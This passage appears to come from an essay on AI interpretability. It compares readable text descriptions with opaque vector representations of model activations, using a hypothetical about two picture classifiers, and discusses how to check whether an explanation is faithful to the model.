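Engels and colleagues translated the vectors into likely words and their probabilities, then made DiffusionGemma rely on that translation. The model still performed normally, so whatever else the vectors contained couldn't have been essential to the tasks tested. This check matters because the words nearest to a vector can be badly misleading when a model acts on the exact numbers, as Khashabi and colleagues showed with GPT-2. The explanations from natural language autoencoders are further from passing such a check, because they leave 20% to 40% of the variation between activations unexplained and changing the text doesn't reliably change what the model does.

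Suppose Dana has two picture classifiers. One stores the description "a blue shape near a yellow triangle". The other stores 512 numbers, and a tool has found that the same description matches its answers on 97 of 100 test pictures. For most purposes, Dana knows about as much about the second classifier as about the first. But changing "blue" to "red" in the description would make only the first classifier pick out red shapes. The description also leaves out whatever in the numbers determines the second classifier's answers on the other three pictures.

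Errors in the text also have different consequences for the two classifiers. If the first classifier's description is wrong, it will often mislabel the examples, so the search is likely to reject it. A wrong translation of the second classifier's numbers misleads Dana but doesn't affect how well the classifier works. Dingeto found the same weakness when testing explanations of activations, where most false details carried no penalty.

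When a model's decision must use text, training for reward can change how the model uses the words. A translation of the vectors that the model never uses avoids this risk, although the translator's own training can distort it.

Dana would also want the tools for vectors when inspecting the first classifier, because its description doesn't show whether the interpreter confuses "near" with "to the left of". Test pictures could expose the mistake, and probes might then help an engineer find where in the network the two meanings get mixed up.
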